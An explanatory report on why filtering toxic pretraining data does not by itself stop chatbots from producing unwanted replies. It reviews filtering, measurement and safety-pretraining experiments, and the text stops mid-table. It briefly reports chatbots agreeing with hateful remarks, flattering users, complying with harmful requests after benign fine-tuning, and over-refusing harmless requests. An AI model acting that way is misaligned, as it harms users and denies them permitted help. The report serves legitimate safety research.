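# Why filtering training data does not by itself prevent unwanted chatbot behavior

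## What is training-data filtering, and what is it meant to prevent?

Training-data filtering means scoring documents before a language model learns from them and deleting those that score above a chosen threshold. The score comes from a word list or from a classifier, a smaller program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category. Developers filter out many kinds of text, including spam and personal data, but this report concerns toxic text. Developers remove it because chatbots learn to write by imitating text, so one that learns from fewer insults should produce fewer. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how developers prepare training text, places toxicity filtering third in the usual order of cleaning, after the removal of low-quality pages and duplicates.

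Most of these filters are crude. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), developers mostly block particular web addresses and explicit profanity, which removes only a small amount of harmful text.

### Five stages behind one reply

Suppose a user complains to a chatbot about a neighbor and adds that everyone from the neighbor's home town is a crook, and the chatbot replies, "Ha, so true." Five stages shaped that reply.

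To train a chatbot, developers first collect a corpus of text, largely from the web. It includes forum threads in which one person sneers at a town and the next person cheers. Developers filter the corpus before training the model on it.

In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across the whole corpus, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which continues any text with something plausible. After a sneering remark about a town, for example, either agreement or an argument would be a plausible continuation.

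Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. They often then adjust it toward answers that people prefer, commonly using a second model that scores answers. If those people liked agreeable replies, a reply such as "Ha, so true" becomes more likely.

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into words. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) describes a loop in which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the system adds one token to the text, and the calculation repeats. A developer can set the system to always choose the most probable token, or to sample at random so that less probable ones sometimes appear. With random sampling, the same complaint can get "Ha, so true" on one try and polite disagreement on the next.

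The live conversation comes last. The model's input contains the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot) and the messages both sides have written so far. A chat has continuity only because the model receives this earlier text again for each reply. A system prompt asking for a fun, supportive friend, or twenty earlier messages of shared grumbling, can make "Ha, so true" a more likely reply without any change to the model.

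Filtering the pretraining corpus influences later stages of training only through the base model, and developers usually do not rely on it alone. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and other unsuitable content out of the pretraining corpus, then training a dedicated safety model after pretraining and merging its behavior into the final system.

### What counts as an unwanted reply

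Toxic language is the most familiar problem. The usual definition, given on Perspective API's *How it Works* page, is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. A chatbot's reply that calls a question about fractions stupid fits this definition. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "instigator effect" for cases where a chatbot itself produces such language, and associates it with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and shut down because of its offensive output.

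A chatbot can also go along with something harmful that the user brought up, by agreeing with a hateful remark or helping with a dangerous request. Dinan and colleagues call the agreeing version the yea-sayer effect. Their example is the reply "I agree with you!", which is harmful only when it responds to a harmful message.

Unwanted behavior also includes unwelcome affection or flattery, from gushing praise to sexual advances. For example, a chatbot asked for a pasta recipe might supply it and add that it has been thinking about the user all day.

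Toxicity classifiers were developed mainly in response to rude comments on websites. The standard one is Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Besides general toxicity, it scores insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text, but not agreement or flattery. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 241 papers that use or study the tool, also stresses that the tool scores a short text in isolation, without the speaker, the target or the preceding conversation. A crude sexual advance might well get a high score, but a reply that simply agrees, such as "Ha, so true", contains nothing the tool is designed to detect.

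### How a filter and its threshold work

In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens 1,000,000 documents, of which 0.6% are toxic. It catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Toxic | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 5,400 | 9,940 | 15,340 |
| Kept | 600 | 984,060 | 984,660 |
| Total | 6,000 | 994,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter succeeds in cutting the toxic share of the corpus to about a tenth of what it was. But nearly two thirds of the documents it deletes are clean, because clean documents are so common that wrongly deleting even 1% of them removes more documents than the filter correctly catches. It also misses 600 toxic documents, and at the same rates about 219,000 would remain in a corpus of 365 million.

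The 0.6% is realistic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that share for C4, a widely used collection of web text of about that size. The figure counts documents with a Perspective score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. C4's makers had already removed pages containing words from a list of profanities and slurs.

A developer who wants fewer than 600 toxic documents to get through the filter can lower the threshold, but this also removes more clean text. When Welbl and colleagues deleted every C4 document that scored above 0.2, 85% of the corpus was left. A threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. The strictest threshold therefore removed more than three quarters of the corpus, although fewer than one document in a hundred counted as toxic at a threshold of 0.5. This is partly because the score measures the classifier's confidence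 that a text is toxic, not how toxic the text is, so a low threshold also removes many documents about which the classifier is merely unsure. Welbl and colleagues give 0.7 to 0.9 as an advisable range for moderating comments.

Real classifiers can also do worse than the invented one. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective API on 491 web pages that experts had labeled by hand. It found 51% of the toxic pages, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The researchers had deliberately stocked the test set with harmful and borderline pages, so the second figure would probably be lower on ordinary web text, where toxic pages are rarer and false alarms would make up more of the flagged pages. They estimate that 2.1% of C4 is toxic, more than three times the figure from Welbl and colleagues, largely because they count material such as disinformation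 and instructions for self-harm as well as abuse. They put pages that merely discuss a harmful topic, such as a medical article on suicide prevention, in a separate category, though a keyword filter may delete those too.

Hartmann and colleagues recount that Perspective API over-flags African-American English and text about gay and transgender people, so a filter built on it disproportionately removes such writing. More precise filtering may discard less useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) lost less useful material by removing single tokens instead of whole documents, although they targeted medical knowledge rather than toxicity.

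### Two ways to measure the result

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure called probability of toxicity in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut them in half, gave the first halves to a model as prompts, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations gets a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the share was 48% on prompts that were not toxic themselves.

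*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of single GPT-2 outputs crossed the same toxicity threshold, so the earlier result does not mean that half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic. If every output carried an independent 4.2% risk, 25 tries would yield at least one toxic text about 66% of the time, so a low rate per output is consistent with a high rate per 25 outputs.

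The measure uses half-sentences for the model to complete rather than conversations, and it misses whatever the classifier misses, including unwanted agreement and affection. Twenty tokens are sometimes too few to judge by, and Welbl and colleagues noticed that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. A developer who uses Perspective API both to filter the corpus and to grade the model cannot learn from the grade what the filter got wrong. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* notice sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody can rerun the old tests as they were.

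Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model goes along with, as judged by a human or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare these rates when they should not, because the rate depends on which requests they chose, how many tries each request got, the decoding settings, the system prompt, and the judge. The number of tries alone can outweigh the other factors. If a model complies one time in ten, its rate is 10% with one try per request, but about 65% with ten independent tries if complying once is enough to count as a success.

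A model can also score zero on attack success rate by refusing every request, so researchers need a separate test for refusals of harmless requests. These tests can give conflicting results. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained a model called SafeLM on filtered and rewritten text, tested it on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and found no increase in refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), using a different set of everyday instructions, reports severe over-refusal in SafeLM. Attack success rate also doesn't measure whether a chatbot insults or propositions someone who asks for a recipe, because every request in the test is harmful by design.

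### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue about filtering often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that toxic training data contributes to bad replies, that it is their only source, and that removing it is enough to prevent them.

The claim that toxic training data contributes to toxic replies is the easiest to test. Researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, then count the bad replies from each. Welbl and colleagues did this with models of 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes similar comparisons. Both found less toxic output after filtering, so the claim is well supported. The comparison is imperfect because filtering also makes the training data smaller. A stricter test would add a third model trained on data with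 the same number of documents removed at random.

The ideal test of whether toxic training text is the only source of bad replies is to train a model on no toxic text. If it still gives bad replies, toxic text is not the only source. In practice every filter misses some toxic text, so when a model trained on filtered data still gives bad replies, researchers can't be sure where they come from. *DATE-LM* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. On one set of test chats, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies 40.7% of the time after further training on data that included some unsafe examples, and 32.0% after further training on benign data alone. The gap is more evidence that bad data contributes. The remaining 32.0% does not establish another source, because Llama had already been pretrained on a huge corpus that the experiment did not control, and toxic text in that corpus could account for some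 or all of those unsafe replies.

In an earlier study, *#MeToo* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser trained a small chatbot on 20,000 Reddit exchanges with swear words removed, then sent it sexual remarks and insults. Some of its replies could still pass for flirtation, and they inferred that biased data was not the cause. Their evidence for this was weak, because they did not train an unfiltered chatbot for comparison, they used only 35 prompts, and removing swear words does not remove flirting. The 2021 paper by Dinan and colleagues, which Rieser co-authored, takes the more defensible position that looking for causes in the data alone is "too simplistic".

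Testing the claim that filtering is enough requires the same matched pair of models but a different comparison. The filtered model must meet an absolute standard, such as a tolerable number of bad replies per million conversations. The unfiltered model only shows how much the filter reduced bad replies, and a filter that halves them could still leave too many. The test must also resemble actual use, so it should be run after post-training, with the real decoding settings and long conversations, and should check for flattery and agreement as well as insults.

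Settling one of these claims does not settle the others. A bad reply might require both toxic training text and a provoking message. Toxic text would then not be the only cause, but removing all of it would still prevent the reply. Or toxic text might be the only cause, and filtering could still fail to prevent bad replies because it missed 600 documents.

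## How much harmful output does filtering remove, and how much remains?

In controlled experiments, strict filtering usually cuts measured toxic output by a third to three quarters. Little toxic output remains when a model writes without a prompt, but a lot remains when the prompt is toxic. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used models far smaller than today's. The results are good evidence that toxic training data matters, but they are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot misbehaves.

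### Clean text after an unfiltered start

The test that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, which uses the first halves of sentences as prompts, contains far more toxicity than ordinary web text. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity score, so half of the 100,000 sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were. More than 27,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must therefore come from sentences that scored as toxic overall.

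This may partly explain their best-known finding, that harmless prompts often lead to toxic text. In the five models they tested, between 44% and 60% of harmless prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. For 327 prompts, every model they tried, including the versions they had modified to be less toxic, produced text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked innocent but ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of", which an expletive is fairly likely to follow.

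Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents. Its probability of producing toxic text fell from 0.33 to 0.09 without a prompt, from 0.48 to 0.23 on harmless prompts, and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts. The extra training therefore cut this probability by nearly three quarters without a prompt, but by only a third on toxic prompts. Further training on toxic documents instead raised the unprompted probability to 0.93.

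GPT-2 had already been trained on a corpus in which 4.3% of documents were toxic, so this was not filtering in the strict sense. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized some of that text, or that toxic examples are harder to unlearn than others. A model never trained on the toxic documents might produce less toxic text.

### Filtering before training begins

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. They also tried checking the model's output instead of filtering its training data. For each reply, the system generated up to four continuations and stopped as soon as a separate classifier gave one of them a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored below 0.01, it returned the one with the lowest score. The table gives the probability of toxicity for each setup.

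| Training data | Share of C4 kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Unfiltered, output checked | 100% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Filtered at 0.05, output checked | 22% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

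Toxic training data is a cause of toxic output. Among models with the same design and number of training steps, stricter filtering lowered toxicity in every column, with one small exception. The mildest filter achieved about half of the total reduction while deleting only 15% of the documents. The strictest filter deleted 78% and still left a 0.41 probability of toxic output on toxic prompts.

Checking the output worked better than even the strictest filter and didn't require discarding any training text. It takes extra computation, since the system may write four replies for each one it sends. Combining the two worked best, so the filter still contributed something that the output check could not.

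The share of toxic output that remains is smaller when measured per continuation than per set of 25 tries. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk and the tries were independent, a probability of 0.87 would mean that about 8% of single continuations were toxic, and 0.41 would mean about 2%. Real prompts vary a lot, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that the strictest filter removed closer to three quarters of the toxic continuations than half.

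The strictest filtering weakened the model, which then predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9% on a test that requires guessing the last word of a passage. People who read its output noticed little difference in grammar or clarity.

### What human readers make of the remainder

Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations from each setup, with at least three raters per text. The average human rating fell along with the Perspective score. The human ratings were an important check because Perspective API had also done the filtering.

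People and the classifier disagreed most about the outputs with the highest scores. Raters found far fewer toxic continuations among those scoring above 0.75 than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the texts the classifier rated as likely toxic were false alarms, because toxic text had become rare. A filter's deletions are also mostly false alarms when toxic text is rare.

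Mentions of identity often triggered high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 from the model trained with the strictest filter. Some of the remaining 0.41 is therefore not toxicity. It is hard to say how much, partly because the raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

### The corpus matters, and so does the kind of filter

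*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports a larger set of experiments from 2023, with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. On C4, deleting every document with a Perspective score above 0.3 left 61% of the data. The probability of toxic output fell from 85% to 55% on toxic prompts and from 42% to 20% on harmless ones. On the Pile, a mix of web pages, books, research papers and code, the same threshold left about as much data but reduced toxicity less, from 89% to 79% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 31% on harmless ones. One possible reason is that the Pile contains whole books, and a single score for a book is a poor measure of any one page. On both corpora, toxicity filtering also made models somewhat worse at recognizing toxic text.

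The experiments also tested quality filters, which keep documents that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books. Toxic generation increased with these filters, rising on harmless prompts from 42% to between 44% and 46%, depending on the threshold.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers ran several filters over samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One of the quality filters kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so it would raise the share of flagged sentences in the corpus by about a quarter. Well-edited writing, particularly novels, can contain plenty of swearing and sex.

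This explanation is incomplete, because in the 2023 experiments toxic generation also rose after researchers removed the highest-quality documents. The increases were also small. On a separate set of prompts about gender, race and religion, quality filtering seemed to raise toxic output from 3.4% to about 4%, but the unfiltered baseline for the toxicity filters scored 3.9% on the same test. The safer conclusion is that quality filtering cannot replace toxicity filtering.

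### Newer experiments with text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a billion-token sample of web text, replacing the documents they deleted with clean ones so that the training data didn't shrink. In a model with one billion parameters, filtering lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.59 to 0.36, a cut of about 40%. The cut was the same size on toxic and harmless prompts. Blocking documents that contained banned words lowered the probability only to 0.45.

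This was close to a best case, because the same classifier both filtered the training data and scored the outputs. When Coalson and colleagues scored the same outputs with another classifier designed to detect stereotypes and other veiled insults, filtering cut toxicity by only 27%.

As an alternative to deletion, the researchers also estimated how much each token in the training data contributed to toxic output, then penalized the model during training for assigning a high probability to the worst 2%. Unlike deletion, which only withholds text from the model, the penalty uses it as an example of what to avoid. The penalty lowered the probability of toxicity to 0.07, compared with 0.36 after filtering, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

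Another alternative to filtering is to rewrite harmful text. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rephrase hateful statements without the abuse while preserving their meaning. A second, smaller model, trained on the original statements, helped identify words to suppress. The system then generated several versions of each statement and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similar meaning.

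Further training on the rewritten text lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.54 to 0.18 in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and from 0.59 to 0.16 in LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta. The best competing method lowered it to 0.42 in GPT2-XL. Much of the reduction came from the small model trained on abuse. When Shao and colleagues used instructions alone to produce the rewrites, the probability in GPT2-XL fell only to 0.48.

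These results don't yet establish that developers should rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. The models had already been pretrained on unfiltered text, and the experiment had no comparison group in which the hateful statements were deleted. The same classifier also helped choose the rewrites and scored the final models. GPT2-XL's output became much less varied, with about half as many distinct word pairs relative to its length, so some of the drop in toxicity may reflect blander, more repetitive writing.

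Measurements of models that people use are harder to interpret. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven older open models, released between 2022 and 2024. They compared base models with the "instruct" versions that developers produce through post-training.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
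| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 98.4% | 20.9% |

These percentages can't be compared with the 25-try figures. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but several are higher than the paper's maximum scores for the same models, so that description can't be quite right. The percentages are more useful for comparing models with each other, and on that comparison post-training helped a lot on harmless prompts and much less on toxic ones.

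Gemma is the most relevant case because its technical report, which Stranisci and Hardmeier quote, describes filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data with both rules and classifiers. Gemma still scored about the same as the other two base models. The filter did not stop it from continuing toxic text with more toxic text, but without an unfiltered Gemma for comparison, nobody can tell how much the filter helped.

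### An experiment with images

In *No Safe Dose* (May 2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues came closer to the ideal test, a model trained on nothing harmful, by working with images. They trained the same image generator on collections of about 8 million pictures with different shares of unsafe images, such as violence, nudity or hateful scenes. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to produce an unsafe picture.

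When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. That share fell to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, the natural level in the collection, and to 16.6% when the classifier detected no unsafe training images. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images regardless of its training data, and some or all of that may be classifier error.

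The classifier might have missed some unsafe pictures, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with four classifiers and deleted every image that any of them flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the collection, but the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. Just 1.0% of the images in the original "clean" collection were flagged as unsafe by at least two of the three additional classifiers, which seems too few to explain the remaining unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues think that the model composes unsafe pictures from parts that are individually safe. For example, a model trained on pictures of knives, people and red paint may be able to depict a stabbing without having seen a picture of one.

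Another possible source was the text encoder, which turns the written prompt into numbers. Other developers had trained it on data outside the experiment's control. Replacing it with an encoder designed to ignore unsafe meanings reduced the remaining unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 9.6%, so part of the problem seemed to come from something other than the training images. The figures also depend on the classifier used, since different classifiers rated between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same model's outputs as unsafe.

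Image generation is only an analogy for dialogue. The image prompts mostly describe the unwanted picture outright, whereas a chatbot can insult or flirt with a user who didn't ask for it. Chatbots also go through post-training and respond to a whole conversation. The difference between types of content may still carry over. Filtering had a clear effect on nudity and sexual content, which a model must be trained on to draw well, but no consistent effect on hateful or humiliating scenes, where the harm depends on what the picture means. Agreeing with a bigoted remark is more like those scenes, because its harm also depends on meaning.

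### Where the remainder comes from

There are at least three explanations for the toxic text that filtered models still produce, apart from false alarms.

Filters miss some toxic documents. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, filtered web text by using a language model to estimate how likely a hateful sentence was to follow each document. They had eleven colleagues label a sample by hand. Of the documents the filter marked to keep, 0.66% were harmful, which would amount to about 2.4 million documents in a corpus the size of C4. The filter also marked many harmless documents for deletion, and they made up 83% of the documents in that group. A second filter would catch some of the missed documents, because filters often flag different things. When Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two classifiers, one flagged only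 36% of the sentences that the other flagged.

A model trained on filtered data can still produce toxic text when the prompt is toxic. If a user writes the first half of an insult, the most natural continuation is the second half, and a model needs very few examples of insults to learn the pattern. With the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried, the probability of toxicity was 0.04 without a prompt, 0.17 with a harmless prompt and 0.41 with a toxic one. Gehman and colleagues found something similar in CTRL, a model that takes a label for the kind of text it should write. With the label for Wikipedia and no prompt, it wrote much less toxic text than the other models. With the same label and a toxic prompt, it produced toxic text 82% of the time, almost as often as with the label for web pages.

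A filtered model may also build harmful sentences out of innocent words. A model that has read crime reports and travel guides has every word it needs to claim that everyone from a certain town is a criminal. Rathi and Radford point out that a filtered model will still have seen "toxic" words in harmless contexts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out dangerous biology, conjectures that toxicity, unlike scientific expertise, requires no precise knowledge.

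These explanations can all be true at once, and the existing experiments do not separate them well. When a model's output gets more toxic as its prompts do, the prompts may be the cause, but they may also be bringing out a habit the model picked up from documents the filter missed. The penalized model's low score in the Coalson experiment doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because a penalty could suppress toxic output whatever its source.

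A better experiment would train a series of models on the same amount of text with increasingly strict filters. It would also train one on a small corpus that people had checked line by line. Researchers would test every model without prompts, with harmless prompts and with toxic ones, and have people read all the flagged outputs. If toxicity comes mainly from toxic documents that the filters missed, it should approach zero in all three tests as the filters get stricter. If it comes mainly from the prompt, it should nearly vanish without one and persist with toxic prompts, mostly as repetition of their content. If models assemble harmful sentences from harmless parts, even the model trained on the hand-checked corpus should produce new harmful sentences that its prompt did not suggest.

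The image experiment comes closest to this design, and it suggests that missed items don't fully explain the remaining harmful output, at least for pictures. For text, missed documents remain a plausible explanation, because in Welbl and colleagues' results, the toxicity of output from toxic prompts was still falling at the strictest filtering threshold, with no sign of leveling off.

The remedy depends on why harmful output remains after filtering. If the filter missed harmful documents, better classifiers would help. If the toxicity comes from the prompt, a developer has to change how the model responds to hostile text, through post-training or a check on its output. Filtering can't do much when the model combines harmless words into a harmful sentence, because there is no harmful document to remove.

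### What filters remove along with the toxic text

Stricter filtering also reduces model quality more for some groups of people than for others, which average quality scores don't show. Before filtering, the model that Welbl and colleagues trained predicted text about male and female actors equally well. After filtering, it did worse on both, with a larger drop for women. Its predictions also worsened more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and most for text about Hispanic Americans. The same happened with tweets in African-American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted poorly. That dialect makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, so there was little of it even before filtering.

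A chatbot with this damage might misunderstand a user who writes in that dialect, or have less to offer about the lives of gay people, while scoring better on every toxicity test. But filtering also helped these users. Human raters' average toxicity score for the model's replies fell from 0.11 to 0.02 when the prompts were tweets in African-American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 when they were tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. With only 100 samples per group, the difference between the groups is within the margin of error. Perspective API still rated the replies to African-American English as considerably more toxic, so a developer who relied on it alone would have seen a gap that human raters did not.

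Stranisci and Hardmeier identified about 128,000 mentions of real people in each of several samples of web pages and recorded which mentions seven filters would remove. A widely used list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries and minorities with roots there, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. A classifier used to clean Dolma, an open training corpus, removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men. Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.8, removed about 0.1% of the mentions in every group.

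Part of the gap between men and women comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it was not among the most common for Western women in the samples overall. Many developers would want to delete some of those pages anyway. But the second most frequent match for the list of obscene words was "sex", which also appears in medical advice and news reports about discrimination. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so they didn't measure how much these deletions change a chatbot's replies. Their method also counts only people famous enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database.

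## Can a model trained only on safe text become less safe?

A toxicity filter also removes examples that could teach a model what abuse looks like, and some researchers argue that this can make the finished chatbot less safe. They reason that a model has to recognize a harmful request to decline it, and that it learns to do this from examples. Post-training supplies some examples, but far fewer than a web-sized corpus does. A model that has seen only the post-training examples may learn to refuse only requests that resemble them, and may stop refusing when a developer trains it further.

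The argument concerns what happens after pretraining, so it is compatible with the finding that filtered base models write less toxic text. Experiments with small models support part of the argument, since text that explains why something is harmful seems to make refusals last longer. There is much less evidence that deleting harmful text leaves a model worse off than keeping it.

### Refusals that fade after further training

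In 2025, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. Two classifiers each gave every web document a harm score from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. The models differed in how the researchers handled documents that scored above 0.

Every model then went through nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, all had attack success rates near zero on four standard sets of harmful requests. The differences appeared only when the researchers trained the models a little further on grade-school math problems. Such benign fine-tuning can, as a side effect, make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

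| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after math training |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of documents that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on documents that scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and decoding that avoids them | about 8% |

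A language model made the rewritten versions by placing harmful material in a context that explains it. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. The refusals are dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a harmful request and explains why. The moral education texts present the same lessons as articles.

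Harm tags are special tokens that the researchers scattered through harmful passages so that the model would associate them with harmful text. During decoding, the system extends several candidate replies at once and estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then continues with the most probable of the rest. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only in post-training, the attack success rate after math training was about 30% instead of 8%. According to *Beyond Safe Data*, the tags are much less effective without this decoding method, so data alone doesn't account for the last drop in the table.

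The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is the only direct evidence here that training on safe text alone is worse than not filtering. Maini and colleagues attribute it to the model's lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, but a difference of five points between two models is small and could come from chance variation between training runs. The "raw" web pages also came from a collection already filtered for educational quality, so the comparison is between a fairly clean corpus and a very clean one. The researchers set up their scoring to miss as little harm as possible, which meant it also flagged many harmless documents. Keeping only documents that scored 0 may therefore have removed a lot of ordinary discussion of sensitive subjects along with the abuse.

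A simpler possible explanation for the larger improvements further down the table is that the model practiced refusing. A dialogue in which an assistant declines to help with a fraud teaches refusal directly, even if the model has never seen a fraudster's own writing. The rewriting step is more relevant to the argument because it adds back harmful subjects without many examples of refusal, though it adds them as explanations rather than as the original text. If the result holds, it supports replacing harmful documents with such explanations, which is still a form of filtering.

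None of this cost the models much general ability. Their average scores on nine standard tests were all between 42.7% and 43.5%.

### When the explanations arrive

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses the same model size, rewritten texts, refusals and tags as the earlier paper. All five of its authors also worked on that paper, so it extends the earlier work rather than independently replicating it. The researchers trained three models on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, then introduced the new material. A fourth model got safe text throughout.

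The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four when tested right after pretraining, with each token picked at random from the ten most probable. The models that got the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. With the decoding method that avoids harm tags, introducing the material at the start of pretraining worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

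The experiment is evidence that adding explanations and refusals to safe text helps. It did not include a model trained on raw text, so it can't show that removing the harmful text did any damage. The models that started on the new material earlier were also trained on more of it in total. The researchers point out that quantity can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on the most new material was not the safest under ordinary decoding.

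Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) provide independent evidence in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on another 500 million tokens, using a different kind of text for each copy. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got harmful scenarios, each with an unsafe draft answer and a critique or correction of it. All the copies then went through the same post-training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and afterward they behaved almost identically.

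The next stage was preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and shifts it toward the preferred one. The preferences rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. The share of harmful requests refused fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on critiques. The gap was wider when the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find greatest common divisors. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and by 6.1 points in the critique copy. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern under preference training in Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, though its copies started with different refusal rates.

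A third copy was trained on documents about how AI systems ought to behave. These documents contained more explicit refusals than the critiques did, but the third copy's own refusals did not last consistently longer than those of the web-text copy. This counts against the idea that the model simply memorized phrases such as "I cannot help with that". Most of the protection disappeared when 500 million tokens of web text came after the critiques instead of before them. This is consistent with the timing experiment, in which the explanations and refusals, once introduced, continued until pretraining ended.

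However, the copy trained on critiques also refused more harmless requests, and classifier scores for the content of its answers showed at most a weak reduction in harm. It may just have kept a stronger general tendency to refuse, since a model that had learned to recognize harm should refuse more precisely.

### Adding abuse on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the argument by adding harmful text instead of removing it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 the same and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

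They then tried to make the models less toxic with a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), preference training, and steering, which adjusts the model's internal numbers while it writes. The table shows average toxicity scores from Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of prompts, some of them hateful, about minority groups.

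| Method | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
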